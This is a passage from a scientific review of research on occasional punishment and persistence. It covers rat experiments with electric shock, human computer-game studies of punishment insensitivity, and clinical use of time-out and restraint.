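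Chen and Amsel nevertheless found that shocks outside the alley can increase persistence if there are enough of them. They put another 20 rats in separate cages for 12 hours a day over six days and gave each rat 72 shocks daily. The shocks lengthened from one second on the first day to five seconds by the last two, for a total of 24 minutes of shock per rat. At first the rats squealed, moved about vigorously and defecated. By the sixth day they mostly rested between shocks, and they were easier to handle than rats that had received none.

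These rats then learned to run for food. When the food stopped, the shocked rats that had always found it left the start box faster than unshocked rats with the same reward history. The shocks made no clear difference to rats that had found food on only half of their runs, but those rats were already persistent. When Chen and Amsel instead gave the shocks between training and extinction, the shocks increased persistence in both groups. In a third experiment, shocks between training and testing also increased resistance to shocks during the test runs.

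Chen and Amsel's rats received hundreds of long shocks, and Banks's received at most a few dozen brief ones, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. But the shocked rats in the first experiment also started faster and turned back less before the food stopped, which suggests that they had become calmer in general, including about handling and new places. Chen and Amsel also consider helplessness as a possible explanation. Animals that have been unable to escape shock sometimes fail to escape later unpleasant events, and a helpless rat might similarly fail to stop running toward an empty dish.

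Resistance can also extend to punishers not used in training, whereas habituation usually applies to a particular stimulus. In a 1969 experiment by Terris, German and Enzie, rats that had run for food despite occasional shock later received either a shock or a blast of air as they ate in their home cages. In both cases, they returned to their food sooner than rats with no experience of shock. Banks and Torney found that training with occasional shock also made rats more resistant to tail pinches.

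### Amsel: fear becomes a signal to keep going

Abram Amsel's explanation is that the animal remains afraid but learns to keep running when it is afraid. Amsel first developed the idea to explain partial reward, where the emotion is frustration, and extended it in 1972 to any event that disrupts behavior. For punishment, it works as follows:

1. The rat receives shocks at the end of the alley, and the alley itself begins to arouse fear.
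2. At first, the fear makes the rat hesitate or turn back.
3. Sometimes the rat runs anyway and finds food. It was afraid while it ran, so the reward strengthens running *in the presence of fear*.
4. When shocks later become continuous the rat is more afraid, but fear has become a cue for running.

A rat with no earlier shocks goes through only the first two steps before it stops. Amsel called the change in the third step counterconditioning, because the reward replaces the rat's old response to a feeling with a new response.

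If this is right, a shock too weak to disrupt running should not build persistence. Linden found support for this in 1974. Occasional shocks of 125 volts did not slow rats in an alley or make them run longer when food stopped. Shocks of 150 volts did, and were more effective than shocks of 175 volts.

Linden (1976), in *The effect of intensity and frequency of intermittent punishment in acquisition*, then varied how often runs ended without food or with a shock. Eighty-four rats made six runs a day. For ten days, depending on the group, two, three or four of the six runs ended either without food or with food followed by a shock of 150 or 175 volts. Control rats always found food and received no shock. Linden then stopped both food and shock for ten days. The table ranks the groups from first (kept running longest) to tenth.

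| Event in training | 2 of 6 runs | 3 of 6 runs | 4 of 6 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No food | 4th | 2nd | 1st |
| Food and 150-volt shock | 7th | 3rd | 6th |
| Food and 175-volt shock | 5th | 8th | 9th |

The control group ranked tenth and last in persistence, so runs without food and runs with shock both increased persistence. Persistence rose with the number of runs without food. It was highest when half the runs brought the weaker shock or a third brought the stronger one. The groups ranked seventh, eighth and ninth did not differ significantly, nor did those ranked fourth and fifth. Young and Speier (1979), in *Punishment and resistance to extinction*, also found signs of a curve in 48 rats that pressed a lever for sugar. About one press in two brought a shock, and the strength of the shock varied by group.

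Linden explains the ranking by how closely the rats' fear during training matched the frustration they later felt at finding an empty dish. Learning to run despite fear helps most when the fear is about as strong as that frustration. On this view, 150 volts on half of the runs produced the best match, while more frequent or stronger shocks produced too much fear. The result also counts against helplessness as an explanation, because the rats given the most frequent and strongest shocks should then have persisted longest, but they were the least persistent of the punished groups.

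But Linden did not measure fear or frustration directly. The levels of fear were inferred from what was already known about shock, and running times during training did not track them closely. The claim that one group's fear was the best match rests mainly on that group's persistence. Missing food also never visibly slowed the rats during training, yet the groups that experienced this ranked first, second and fourth in persistence. That is hard to explain if an event has to disrupt running to build persistence. Amsel could reply that the rats were frustrated without slowing down, but then we can't use running speed to judge whether the necessary emotion was present.

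Linden's experiment also does not show what share of punished runs makes a rat most resistant to *punishment*, because the final test only took away the food.

### Capaldi: what matters is the next trial

E. J. Capaldi's explanation relies on memory instead of emotion. When a rat starts a run, it still remembers how the previous one ended. If the previous run ended in shock and this one ends in food without shock, the reward makes the memory of shock a cue for running. When every run is later punished, the rat starts each run after the first with a memory of shock. A rat trained with occasional shocks has already learned to run with that memory, while a rat without such training has learned to run only with memories of safe food.

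On this account the order of the runs matters as well as the number of shocks. Suppose a rat makes six runs a day, with P for a run that ends in food and shock and R for a run that ends in food alone. Each of these days has three shocks:

| Order of runs | Times a safe run follows a shock | Shocks in a row before that safe run |
|---|---|---|
| R R R P P P | 0 | none |
| R P R P R P | 2 | 1 |
| P R P R P R | 3 | 1 |
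| P P P R R R | 1 | 3 |

Capaldi's theory predicts that the first order should build the least resistance, and the third more than the second. The prediction for P P P R R R is less simple. It has only one useful pairing, but the rat starts the fourth run with the memory of three shocks in a row, which is the closest match to continuous punishment. With enough days of training, this order could produce the greatest resistance. (The comparison ignores memories that last overnight. If the rat remembers yesterday's last run, R R R P P P also provides one useful pairing each morning.)

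If rats only get used to shock, all four orders should help them about equally. Amsel's explanation has no specific rule about order, but it could allow for some effect of order if fear is strongest just after a shock.

In 1972, Capaldi and Levy tested whether the order of punished and unpunished runs affects rats' resistance to later punishment. One group received food without shock after punished runs, while another received it before punished runs but not after. Both groups had the same number and percentage of shocks. When every run was later punished, the first group persisted longer than the second, and longer than a third group whose rewarded runs had followed runs without food.

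In a second experiment, Capaldi and Levy gave every group of rats the same number of large and small rewards, so total reward could not explain differences between the groups. The groups differed in which size of reward followed a shock. The larger the reward after punished runs, the longer the rats later resisted continuous punishment.

The size of the reward that comes with the shock also affects how much the shock suppresses behavior. Ferraro (1966), in *Persistence to continuous punishment as a function of amount of reinforcement*, trained four groups of rats to press a bar for 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 or 0.08 cubic centimeters of water, then added a shock to every press. Shock suppressed pressing less when each press earned more water. These rats had no history of occasional punishment to learn from, so they may simply have tolerated more pain for a larger reward.

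Dyck, Mellgren and Nation ran an even closer test in 1974. Two groups of rats found food alone on 66% of runs, no food on 17%, and punishment on 17%. The only systematic difference in their training was whether punishment or a lack of food came just before a reward. In one group, rewarded runs followed the punished runs but not the runs without food, and in the other it was the reverse. With six runs, the first group's order might be P R R R R N and the second's N R R R R P, where P means punishment, R means food alone, and N means no food. The first group later kept running longer under continuous punishment, and the second kept running longer when the food stopped.

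Capaldi's theory also helps explain a result that otherwise looks like a failure to find the effect. In 1968 and 1969, Fallon trained thirsty rats that earned a reward on half of their trials, and compared three ways of adding shocks with no shocks at all. Shocks on every rewarded trial produced no extra resistance. Haddad points out that these rats never got a reward without a shock, so no shock was ever followed by the shock-free reward the theory requires. Shocks on the unrewarded trials increased resistance only when the test included shock. Shocks on half of the rewarded trials and half of the unrewarded trials increased resistance whether or not the test included shock. This pattern fits the theory, but Haddad worked out the explanation after the results were known.

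Haddad also used Capaldi's theory to question a 1973 experiment by Banks. Rats climbed for food in one apparatus and ran for it in another, and they were shocked on some of the climbing trials. Both responses became more resistant to punishment, so Banks concluded that persistence did not depend mainly on the particular response. But the trials came in random order, so a rewarded run must sometimes have come right after a punished climb. According to the theory, those trials would have taught the rat to run while remembering the shock.

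People may also base their choices on short sequences of past outcomes. *The partial-reinforcement extinction effect and the contingent-sampling hypothesis* describes choice experiments whose results fit a model in which people pick the option that had the best outcomes in similar past situations. The model fit best when it defined similarity by the last four outcomes. Partial reward made people keep choosing an option longer after rewards stopped, but this effect was much smaller than the opposite effect during training, when partial reward made them choose the option less often.

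#### Linden's objection

Linden argued that the 1976 results contradict Capaldi's theory. Under that theory, groups with more punished runs should have persisted longer, because they should have had more transitions from shock to safe food or longer series of shocks before safe food. Among the punished rats, those with the most shocks did not persist longer.

The number of transitions changes little. If *k* of six runs bring a shock in random order, the expected number of times a safe run follows a shock is *k*(6 − *k*)/6. That is 1.3 a day for two shocks, 1.5 for three and 1.3 for four. Linden excluded orders with four shocks in a row, which raises the last figure to 1.5.

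The objection is stronger when it rests on the length of the series. The average number of consecutive shocks before a safe run rises from 1.2 with two shocks a day to 1.5 with three and 1.8 with four. Capaldi's theory therefore predicts somewhat greater persistence with more bad runs. This prediction holds for the rats that sometimes found no food but not for those that received shocks.

A defender of Capaldi could reply that Linden tested the rats with missing food, not with shock. The memory of several strong shocks in a row may be less like the memory of an empty dish than the memory of a single shock is, so less of the training would carry over. That is possible, but nobody has a scale for comparing a shock with an empty dish, so the reply could explain almost any ranking.

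### Does resistance to shock carry over to missing food?

Brown and Wagner's other results suggest that persistence is not a single general trait that training can strengthen. They tested some rats by punishing them on every run and others by stopping the food. Rats trained with shock and rats trained with missing food did not do equally well in these tests.

| Training | When food stopped | When every run brought food and shock |
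|---|---|---|
| Food always, shock on half of runs | Intermediate | Most persistent |
| Food on half of runs, no shock | Most persistent | Intermediate |
| Food always, no shock | Least persistent | Least persistent |

Each kind of training helped in both tests, but helped most with the event the rats had already experienced. Mellgren, Haddad, Williams and Conkright found a similar pattern in 1975 with missing and delayed food. Rats that had sometimes found no food kept responding longer in extinction, and rats that had sometimes waited for food kept responding longer when it was always delayed.

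Banks and Torney, however, found that the same training increased resistance to shock but not to missing food. They suggested that their reward or their shock had been too small. They had used one pellet and a shock of 0.3 milliamperes for a tenth of a second, whereas Brown and Wagner had used three times the reward and twice the shock.

Reward size is unlikely to be the whole reason, because Linden's rats also received only one small pellet per run and every shocked group outlasted the controls. Shock strength is a more likely explanation. Linden suggested that Banks and Torney's shock had not disrupted running, which would also explain why 125 volts had no effect in the 1974 experiment. But Banks had found that a shock of the same strength increased resistance to continuous punishment. So if disruption is necessary, it seems to be necessary only for carry-over to missing food.

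In the experiment by Dyck and colleagues, both groups persisted longer than rats that had always found food, whichever test they faced. This seems to support carry-over, but both groups had experienced missing food as well as shock during training, so the comparison can't show that shock alone made rats more persistent when food stopped.

#### Adding shock to missing food

Haddad asked whether the effects of different kinds of bad runs add together. In the first experiment, 48 rats made five runs a day. Some always found food, some sometimes found none, and others had a mixture of runs with no food, food with a shock, and food after a 30-second wait. Half of the rats in each group had 60 training runs and half had 180. The shorter training included 18 transitions from a bad run to a good one, and the longer training included 54. In the mixed groups, each kind of bad run accounted for a third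 of these transitions.

Haddad expected 18 transitions from missing food to be enough for the maximum effect. The longer mixed training included those 18 plus 36 involving shock or delay, so it should have produced more persistence than missing food alone. The mixed group was more persistent only for the first three days of extinction, probably because these rats were already running faster when training ended. After that, the two groups were about equal. With the shorter training, the mixed group was less persistent than the rats that had experienced only missing food. All of these groups were more persistent than the rats that had always found food.

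One possible reason was that the rats had blended the different bad runs in memory. Haddad tested this with 40 more rats, giving some only one kind of bad run at a time, in two-day blocks. Separating the events did not help. Haddad concluded that the effects of different kinds of training add together unless training with the test event has already had its maximum effect, but acknowledged that the idea of addition might have to be abandoned.

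The case for dropping it is stronger than Haddad acknowledges. The shorter mixed training included six transitions from missing food, and no group had those transitions without the shocks and delays, so they may have produced all of the mixed group's extra persistence. Haddad also used shocks of 0.3 milliamperes, the strength at which Banks and Torney had found no carry-over. In the final test, all the rats faced missing food, not continuous punishment.

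The shock came when a rat broke a light beam just inside the goal box. A few rats learned to stop short, break the beam with their noses and then walk in. A rat that does this keeps running under punishment, but it has learned to avoid the shock rather than endure it. Haddad moved the beam for the second experiment.

Pineño (2004), in *Differential Effects of Nonreinforcement and Punishment in Humans*, found that punishment and the absence of reward also affected people differently. Participants learned about two cues that each led to a good outcome only some of the time. On the other trials, one cue led to a neutral outcome and the other to an unpleasant one. People kept responding strongly to the cue with neutral outcomes but responded much less to the other. This doesn't contradict Brown and Wagner, because the experiment measured responding under these mixed outcomes rather than resistance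 to a later change.

### Telling the explanations apart

Amsel's theory made no predictions about order effects or memory, although he criticized neither. Haddad objected that it was also vague about carry-over. Amsel thought that persistence passed between "overlapping systems" with similar emotional effects, but he didn't say in advance which events overlap. We can only tell whether shock and missing food overlap by testing whether training with shock increases resistance to missing food, so the theory fits either result. Haddad proposed a simpler rule, that training carries over best to the same event. This rule makes clearer predictions, but it doesn't explain why training with shock should carry over to air blasts and tail pinches.

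The experiments on order are the best evidence for any of the three explanations, because they held the number of shocks constant. They show that getting used to shock can't fully explain the resistance, but they don't rule out a role for fear. A rat that has just received a shock may remember it and also be more afraid, so food without shock on the next run could strengthen running in response to either the memory or the fear.

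Leaving more time between runs would help to separate these explanations. Most of the alley experiments left only minutes between runs. *Avian Emotions* points out that, when trials come close together, a lingering trace of the last outcome can produce seemingly emotional effects without any emotion. An experimenter could repeat the comparison between shock before safe food and shock after it with one run a day. If order stopped mattering but occasional shock still built resistance, a short-lived memory could not be the cause of that resistance. If order still mattered, the rat must have carried something over from the day before, and only a separate measure of fear could show whether that was a memory or an emotion.

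A second test would compare the same shocks given inside and outside the alley. Banks found that shocks elsewhere did not protect rats, and Chen and Amsel found that a much larger number did, but neither experiment included a comparison that varied the number and location of shocks together. If a few shocks protected rats only when given in the alley, while hundreds protected them wherever they were given, both habituation and learning during rewarded runs would contribute to resistance.

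It is also unclear how long the resistance lasts. *Delaying extinction weakens the partial reinforcement extinction effect* (2022) reports that the effect of partial reward shrinks when time passes between training and extinction. Banks put safe runs between occasional and continuous punishment, which is different from a long wait with no runs.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from brief electric shocks. Air blasts and tail pinches were used only in tests after training with shock, and Deur and Parke's experiment was rare in using something else, a buzzer, during training. *Incentive or Habit Learning in Amphibians?* used strong salt water instead of shock, on half of the toads' training trials, but then tested the toads in extinction rather than under continuous punishment. Unlike shock, fines, lost points and time-out take away some of the reward that is supposed to teach the animal to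 keep going, and this difference matters for all three theories. To test these penalties, an experimenter would have to vary the loss and the remaining reward separately, then make the loss follow every response.

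## Whether the learner notices what caused the punishment

An animal may keep responding under punishment because it has got used to the punisher, because it has learned to carry on despite fear, or because it doesn't know that its own responding is the cause. Rare punishment makes this last explanation more likely, because an animal that responds often makes many unpunished responses for each punished one. Experiments since 2019 suggest that many rats and people who keep getting punished dislike the punisher as much as others do, but haven't worked out which of their actions causes it.

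### One costly response among many

Researchers usually measure contingency as the difference between two probabilities, a formula that *Bridging the divide between causal illusions in the laboratory* explains:

contingency = P(punisher | response) − P(punisher | no response)

The vertical bar means "given". If every response brings a shock and shocks never come at other times, the contingency is 1 − 0 = 1. If only one response in ten brings a shock, it is 0.1 − 0 = 0.1.

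A contingency of 0.1 can be easy to detect. In this example a response comes before every shock, so an animal with only one available response has little else to link to the shock. Detection becomes harder when unpleasant events also happen for other reasons. The table shows a hypothetical case in which an unrelated shock comes on a tenth of all occasions, and the animal responds on 50 occasions and waits on another 50.

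| Punishment | Responses with a shock | Waits with a shock | Contingency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every response | 50 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 0.9 |
| One response in ten | 9 or 10 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 0.09 |

The difference between 50 and 5 is obvious, but the difference between 9 or 10 and 5 could easily be due to chance. The animal would need roughly 120 responses and 120 waits before the gap was twice its typical random error.

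An animal that responds almost constantly also rarely finds out what happens when it doesn't. *Dysphoric Mood States are Related to Sensitivity to Temporal Changes in Contingency* gives the example of a person who responds on 18 of 20 occasions. If one response in ten is punished, this person can expect about two punishers after responding and none after the two pauses. But if punishers came on a tenth of occasions whatever the person did, both pauses would still go unpunished 81% of the time (0.9²), so they barely help the person identify the cause. If every response were punished, the person would notice the two unpunished pauses immediately.

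People are fairly good at judging whether they caused something, at least under favorable conditions. In *When is a causal illusion an illusion?* (Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe, 2024), 371 students clicked on a circle until they gained points, lost points or saw no change. In half of the trials a click caused the event, and in the other half the event happened regardless of their clicks. The students then judged whether they had caused it, and by the middle of the session they were right about 80% of the time. Students who clicked faster more often said they had caused events that they had not. Students were also more likely to say they had caused gains than losses. Their task was easier than the one most punished people face, because the instructions told them what to look for and they received feedback after every answer.

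### Two levers, one of them costly

In *Punishment insensitivity emerges from impaired contingency detection*, Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Ma and colleagues (2019) asked why some rats keep pressing a lever that brings shocks. They trained 48 rats to press two levers for food, each on VI 30 s. For the next six days, pressing one lever also turned on a ten-second cue on VI 60 s, and the cue ended with a half-second shock. Pressing the other lever turned on a different cue on the same schedule, without shock. The rats could use both levers throughout each one-hour session.

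If a rat pressed the punished lever 12 times a minute, about one press in 13 would turn on that lever's cue, and the shock would come ten seconds after that press. The punishment was therefore both occasional and delayed, although the cue filled the delay.

The task let the researchers separate three reasons why a rat might go on pressing:

- If the shock bothers a rat less than it bothers others, the rat should also slow down less while the warning cue is on.
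- If food matters more to the rat, it should have pressed faster before the shocks began, and the shocks should hardly slow it on either lever.
- If the rat hasn't detected which lever brings the shock, it should fear the cue and work for food like any other rat, and fail only to favor the safe lever.

A program that groups similar animals sorted the rats into 15 that were sensitive to punishment and 33 insensitive ones. The two groups had pressed equally fast before punishment, and they slowed down equally during the warning cue. The sensitive rats cut back sharply, but only on the punished lever. The insensitive rats cut back a little on both levers, much as rats do when shocks come regardless of what they do. This pattern doesn't fit an overriding appetite for food, and the researchers concluded that the insensitive rats had failed to connect pressing with the shock.

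When the researchers let the program form three groups, the third group was four rats, all female, that hardly pressed either lever at first. By the fourth day these rats were selectively avoiding the punished lever, so strong fear of the situation had delayed their discrimination but not prevented it.

The conclusion depends on ruling out other explanations, because rats can't report what they believe. A punishment-insensitive rat might know which lever is dangerous and still fail to hold back. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues reply that these rats did hold back during the cue, so any failure to hold back would have to be specific to the punished lever press.

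The groups' equal fear of the cue may also reflect differences in shock strength. The researchers raised the shock from 0.3 milliamperes to as much as 0.6 for rats that were not suppressing, and the insensitive group's shocks rose more over the six days. If those rats were tougher, the stronger shocks could have hidden the difference. However, shock strength did not predict how much a rat feared the cue on the last day, which makes this explanation less likely.

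Rats can learn which lever causes an equally rare shock when the arrangement is simpler. In *Instrumental aversion coding in the basolateral amygdala*, every tenth press on one lever brought a 0.4-milliampere shock, and the eight rats strongly avoided that lever. *Disinhibition of ventral tegmental area during initial punishment learning* reports the same selective avoidance with the same schedule. In both experiments the rats learned with one lever at a time, so they did not have to work out which of two recent presses had caused the shock. There was also no ten-second delay before the shock.

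*Risk of punishment influences discrete and coordinated encoding of reward-guided actions* describes an even more specific effect. Rats that faced a fairly low risk of punishment for a nose poke became slow and hesitant at that poke, and often broke it off halfway. They still collected their food as fast as before, although collecting it required the same movement. So an animal can trace a punisher to its cause even when the punisher is rare. Rarity probably makes this hardest when the animal is doing several things at once and the punisher comes late.

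### Planets and pirates

People, unlike rats, can say what they think is causing their losses. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment insensitivity in humans is due to failures in instrumental contingency learning*, turned the rat task into a computer game for 135 students. Players clicked on two planets, and each click had a 50% chance of earning 100 points. After six minutes, each click also had a 20% chance of attracting a ship. One planet attracted pirate ships, which took a fifth of the player's points six seconds later, and the other attracted friendly ships. Players could sometimes spend points on a shield, but the best way to protect their points was to avoid clicking on the pirates' planet.

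After nine minutes, 43 students strongly preferred the safe planet and 92 did not. Both groups disliked the attacks equally and knew which ship carried them out. The 92 rated rewards slightly lower than the others, the opposite of what we would expect if they were too drawn to rewards. The two groups differed most in how well they knew which planet attracted which ship.

Their beliefs were wrong but consistent. The researchers asked how likely each planet was to attract each ship, and how likely each ship was to attack. From those answers they could closely predict how dangerous a student thought each planet was:

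P(attack | planet) = P(pirates | planet) × P(attack | pirates) + P(friendly ship | planet) × P(attack | friendly ship)

If someone thinks that each planet attracts pirates 20% of the time, that pirates always attack, and that friendly ships never do, they will put the risk at 20% for each planet and have no reason to prefer either one. The true risks, without a shield, are 20% and zero.

The ship appeared 1.5 seconds after the click that attracted it, and a fast player may already have clicked on the other planet by then, which might cause confusion about which click was responsible. In the first of three experiments in *A cognitive pathway to punishment insensitivity* (Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues, 2023), it made no significant difference whether a group saw the ship after 0, 1.5 or 3 seconds. But the attack still came six seconds after the ship, so the total delay between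 click and loss varied only from six to nine seconds.

### Telling people what causes their losses

After three blocks of punishment, the 2023 experiments added an explanation of which planet attracted the pirates and which attracted friendly ships. Players had to pass a short test on this before playing a final three-minute block.

The players fell into three groups. *Sensitive* players had learned to avoid the pirates' planet before anyone explained it. *Unaware* players had not, but avoided it as thoroughly as the sensitive players once they knew. *Compulsive* players still clicked on it often after the explanation. Zeng, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Causal inference and cognitive-behavioral integration deficits drive stable variation*, found the same groups among 267 people from 24 countries.

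| Experiment | Players | Chance that a click brings a ship | Sensitive | Unaware | Compulsive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, first | 167 | 20% | 20% | 55% | 25% |
| 2023, second | 143 | 10%, 20% or 40% | 26% | 42% | 32% |
| 2023, third | 94 | 10% or 40% | 35% | 41% | 23% |
| Zeng and colleagues | 267 | 10% or 40% | 26% | 47% | 27% |

In every experiment, most of the players who had failed to learn from experience changed their behavior when they were told the cause. This resembles the earlier finding that an instruction can offset a delay. It is also good evidence that these players already cared about their losses, because the explanation didn't make the losses any larger.

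Inattention probably doesn't explain the insensitive players' behavior, since the researchers excluded anyone who failed simple attention checks. In the 2023 experiments, this removed almost half of the participants, so the percentages describe only the players who passed.

Compulsive players are harder to explain. They had passed the test, yet on average they kept blaming the safe planet for some of the attacks. Many corrected their beliefs and came to like the pirates' planet less, but this changed their clicking much less than it did in the other groups. Some may have thought their approach was working. Among players with a 20% chance of a ship, compulsive players had gained about 270 points in the last block before the explanation, while unaware players had lost about 315. But this difference accounted for only about 5% of the variation in who became compulsive.

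The word "compulsive" only describes what people did in the game. Mrkonja, Marchant and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Punishment Sensitivity with a Novel Conditioned Punishment Task*, found the same three groups among 188 people, but answers to questions about obsessive-compulsive behavior, drinking, depression and anxiety did not distinguish the groups.

### Habit and valuation

Researchers often attribute persistence under punishment to habit, as Jones and colleagues did for rats seeking cocaine. A person acting from habit might not notice how often they click on each planet, or might keep the same split despite knowing that a different one would be better. Zeng and colleagues therefore asked players after each block how they had divided their clicks and which division would have earned the most points.

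In all three groups, both answers closely matched what the players had done. Compulsive players knew that they were still clicking on the pirates' planet and thought it was a good strategy. This is strong evidence that they weren't clicking automatically. It is weaker evidence of what they intended beforehand, because they answered after playing and some may have been justifying what they had just done.

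The groups also did not differ in how much they disliked attacks, and the data favored no difference over a difference by about 14 to 1. Ratings of rewards differed slightly between groups, but all three liked rewards. All three also learned to dislike the pirate ship before the explanation. Their opinions of the planets differed greatly, because only the sensitive players came to prefer the safe planet through experience.

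These results don't rule out habit or weak aversion in other settings. The players had clicked for only a few minutes and could lose only points, whereas the rats in cocaine experiments had trained for weeks and were working for a drug.

### Lasting differences or luck?

First author Liz Zeng recalls in *Why don't some of us learn from punishment?* that before 2025, the researchers disagreed about what the groups meant. Some thought people differed in lasting ways, while others thought chance decided who solved the game. Chance could plausibly produce such sharply separated groups, because a player who happens to stay on the safe planet for a while sees only friendly ships, which makes the pattern easier to spot. A player who keeps alternating sees both kinds and learns little.

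Zeng and colleagues retested their players after six months and got usable data from 128. The game chose the dangerous planet at random, so remembering the old answer helped little. Most players fell into the same group as before, and a player's first result predicted the second better than questionnaires about cognitive flexibility, habits and drinking did. Players who dropped to a worse group described themselves as less flexible thinkers than players who stayed in the same group.

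A player's original group accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in their later group, and part of that may be due to punishment frequency rather than the player. Every player returned to the same frequency as before, and frequency affects which group people fall into. Facing rare attacks both times made a player more likely to be compulsive both times. Switching half of the players to the other frequency would have shown how much of the stability was personal.

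### Does rarity itself make the cause harder to find?

The 2019 rat experiment cannot show whether punishment frequency matters, because every rat had the same punishment schedule. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues suspected that the VI 60 s shock schedule had made many of the rats insensitive to punishment, but they did not test more frequent shocks. The 2021 game and the first 2023 experiment also used a single frequency, 20%.

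In the second 2023 experiment, players avoided the pirates' planet more when 40% of clicks brought a ship than when 20% or 10% did, and rarer ships made players more likely to be compulsive. But players also lost less when attacks were rarer, so they had less reason to avoid them.

A common gambling task for rats presents the same difficulty. *Cocaine intake correlates with risk-taking behavior and affects estrous cycling* describes a version in which one lever gives a small, safe reward and the other gives a larger reward with a chance of shock that rises from 0 to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points. Before each set of free choices, the rats must try each lever four times so they experience the current risk. *Effects of reproductive experience on cost-benefit decision making in female rats* reports that the rats chose the larger reward less as the risk rose. They may simply have responded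 to the more frequent shocks.

The third 2023 experiment separated rarity from cost, and Zeng and colleagues used the same design. For some players, 10% of clicks on the pirates' planet brought an attack that took 40% of their points. For others, 40% of clicks brought an attack that took 10%. The average cost of a click was the same:

0.1 × 40% = 0.4 × 10% = 4% of the player's points

A click earned 50 points on average, so, ignoring shields, anyone with more than 1,250 points could expect a net loss from clicking on the pirates' planet. Players with frequent attacks had, if anything, less to gain from avoiding them, because only one ship could come at a time and more of their clicks fell while a ship was already on the screen and could not attract another. In both experiments, they still avoided the planet more than players with rare, severe attacks did.

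This is the best evidence that rarity weakens punishment apart from its effect on the average loss. The effect was modest, though, with frequency accounting for about 6% of the variation in avoidance before the explanation in Zeng and colleagues' experiment. They also found that frequency made no further difference once they took the three groups into account, and concluded that it works by changing which group a person falls into. This reasoning is close to circular, because they had defined the groups by how much people avoided the planet.

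Part of the effect also has a simpler explanation. Players who were attacked often had more attacks to learn from in the same nine minutes, much as Beecroft and colleagues' rats received more shocks per press on a richer schedule. An experimenter would have to compare players after the same number of attacks to find out whether they learn less from each attack when attacks are rare.

*Early contingency information enhances human punishment sensitivity*, a preprint on 195 people, compared explaining the cause of punishment before and after people experienced it. An early explanation helped people avoid punishment when 40% of responses led to it, but helped relatively little when only 10% did. A shortage of attacks to learn from cannot easily explain the weak effect at 10%, because these players knew the cause from the start. The preprint concludes that people understood the task and were not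 acting from habit, but failed to use what they knew when choosing.

One reason may be that experience seems to contradict the warning. Suppose a player reads which planet attracts pirates but clicks on it ten times anyway. If each click has a 10% chance of bringing a pirate ship, there is a 35% chance that none will come (0.9¹⁰), compared with less than 1% if the chance per click is 40% (0.6¹⁰). A player who sees ten safe clicks may decide that the warning was exaggerated, or that the risk is worth taking. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues call rare punishment a "punishment trap" because the mistaken beliefs people form under it are harder to correct later.

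None of these experiments included continuous punishment, since attacks followed at most 40% of clicks, and none measured recovery after punishment ended. People in them also chose between two similar actions, whereas many of the older experiments gave a pigeon one key or a rat one lever. A rat with a single lever will still press less if it associates its shocks with the whole box, so its mistake about the cause may be hard to detect. Failure to find the cause should matter more when a learner can stop one action and keep the others, as in the game.

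## Occasional and delayed punishment in treatment and classrooms

Therapists and teachers mostly use punishers such as time-out, reprimands and brief restraint, which are milder than those used in laboratories. They can't watch everyone all the time, so they deliver many of these punishers only occasionally or late. The experiments are small, often with one to five people, and their results conflict. Occasional punishment seems better at keeping a behavior rare than at making it rare in the first place.

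### Time-out for one disruptive act in three

Hall (2015), in *Variable-Interval and Variable-Ratio Schedules of Punishment by Timeout from Positive Reinforcement*, describes an early experiment by Clark, Rowbury, Baer and Baer (1973). An eight-year-old girl received time-outs for disruptive behavior. Each time-out lasted at least three minutes and ended only after she had been quiet for 15 seconds. At first every disruptive act led to a time-out, and the behavior fell almost to zero. The researchers then punished, on average, one act in four, then one in eight, then one in three.

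Giving the girl a time-out for one in three disruptive acts worked about as well as giving one every time, and one in four was only slightly worse. With one in eight, she was disruptive much more often. So the effect was not proportional to the share of acts punished.

A child in time-out has less opportunity to disrupt a class, which could make time-out look more effective than it is. But if a child is still disruptive 12 times an hour and one act in three brings a three-minute time-out, the child spends only 12 minutes of the hour in time-out. Lost opportunity could not then explain a fall in disruption almost to zero.

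The order of the schedules matters more. Punishing one act in four was tried right after continuous punishment, when the girl was hardly disruptive, so this schedule only had to keep the behavior low. Punishing one in three was tried after the behavior had become more frequent again, and it still brought the rate down. That is a harder test, but she had already had plenty of experience with time-out by then, and the result comes from only one child.

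### How much a time-out costs

The severity of a time-out depends on what the learner misses. A rough measure is the length of the time-out multiplied by the usual rate of reward. A pigeon that earns food once a minute loses, on average, a third of a food delivery during a 20-second time-out. A child sent out of a boring lesson may lose nothing, or even be glad to leave.

Time-out also reduces total reward, which might slow responding whether or not responding causes the time-outs. Hall describes a 1977 experiment by Branch, Nicholson and Dworkin that separated this effect from punishment. Pigeons pecked for food that became available about once a minute, and one peck in three, on average, brought a 20-second time-out. Pecking fell by roughly 35% to 50%. It did not fall when similarly timed time-outs came regardless of what the birds did, so the loss of food alone didn't cause the drop.

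Time-outs on interval schedules have often done much less. In 1953, Ferster found that time-outs on VI 60 s did not change pigeons' pecking, and in 1984, Lattal found that pigeons pecked faster when time-outs came on VI 50 s. At one peck a second, VI 50 s punishes about one peck in 51, compared with one in three in Branch's experiment. But in 1990, Dunn found that pigeons pecked less on each of two keys when time-outs came on schedules from VI 45 s to VI 180 s.

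Hall's pigeons slowed down most when one peck in two or three brought a time-out. Interval schedules slowed them only at the shortest intervals tested. As with the eight-year-old girl, a mild punisher had to be fairly frequent to have much effect.

### Thinning the schedule for self-injury

Staff who have to punish every instance of a behavior must watch the person constantly. Lerman and colleagues (1997), in *Effects of Intermittent Punishment on Self-Injurious-Behavior*, asked whether treatment could start with continuous punishment and then gradually make it less frequent, which is called thinning the schedule. They treated five people with profound intellectual disabilities who injured themselves. A functional analysis, which tests what maintains a behavior, indicated that the self-injury did not depend on attention or other social consequences.

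The punisher was time-out for one person and brief restraint for the other four. Punishing every instance greatly reduced self-injury in all five. But when the researchers used a fixed-interval schedule of two or five minutes without gradual thinning, self-injury rose to about its original level in four of them. For these four, the researchers then thinned the schedule gradually from continuous punishment to the same intervals. Self-injury stayed low in two people, but intermittent punishment failed in the other two despite repeated attempts.

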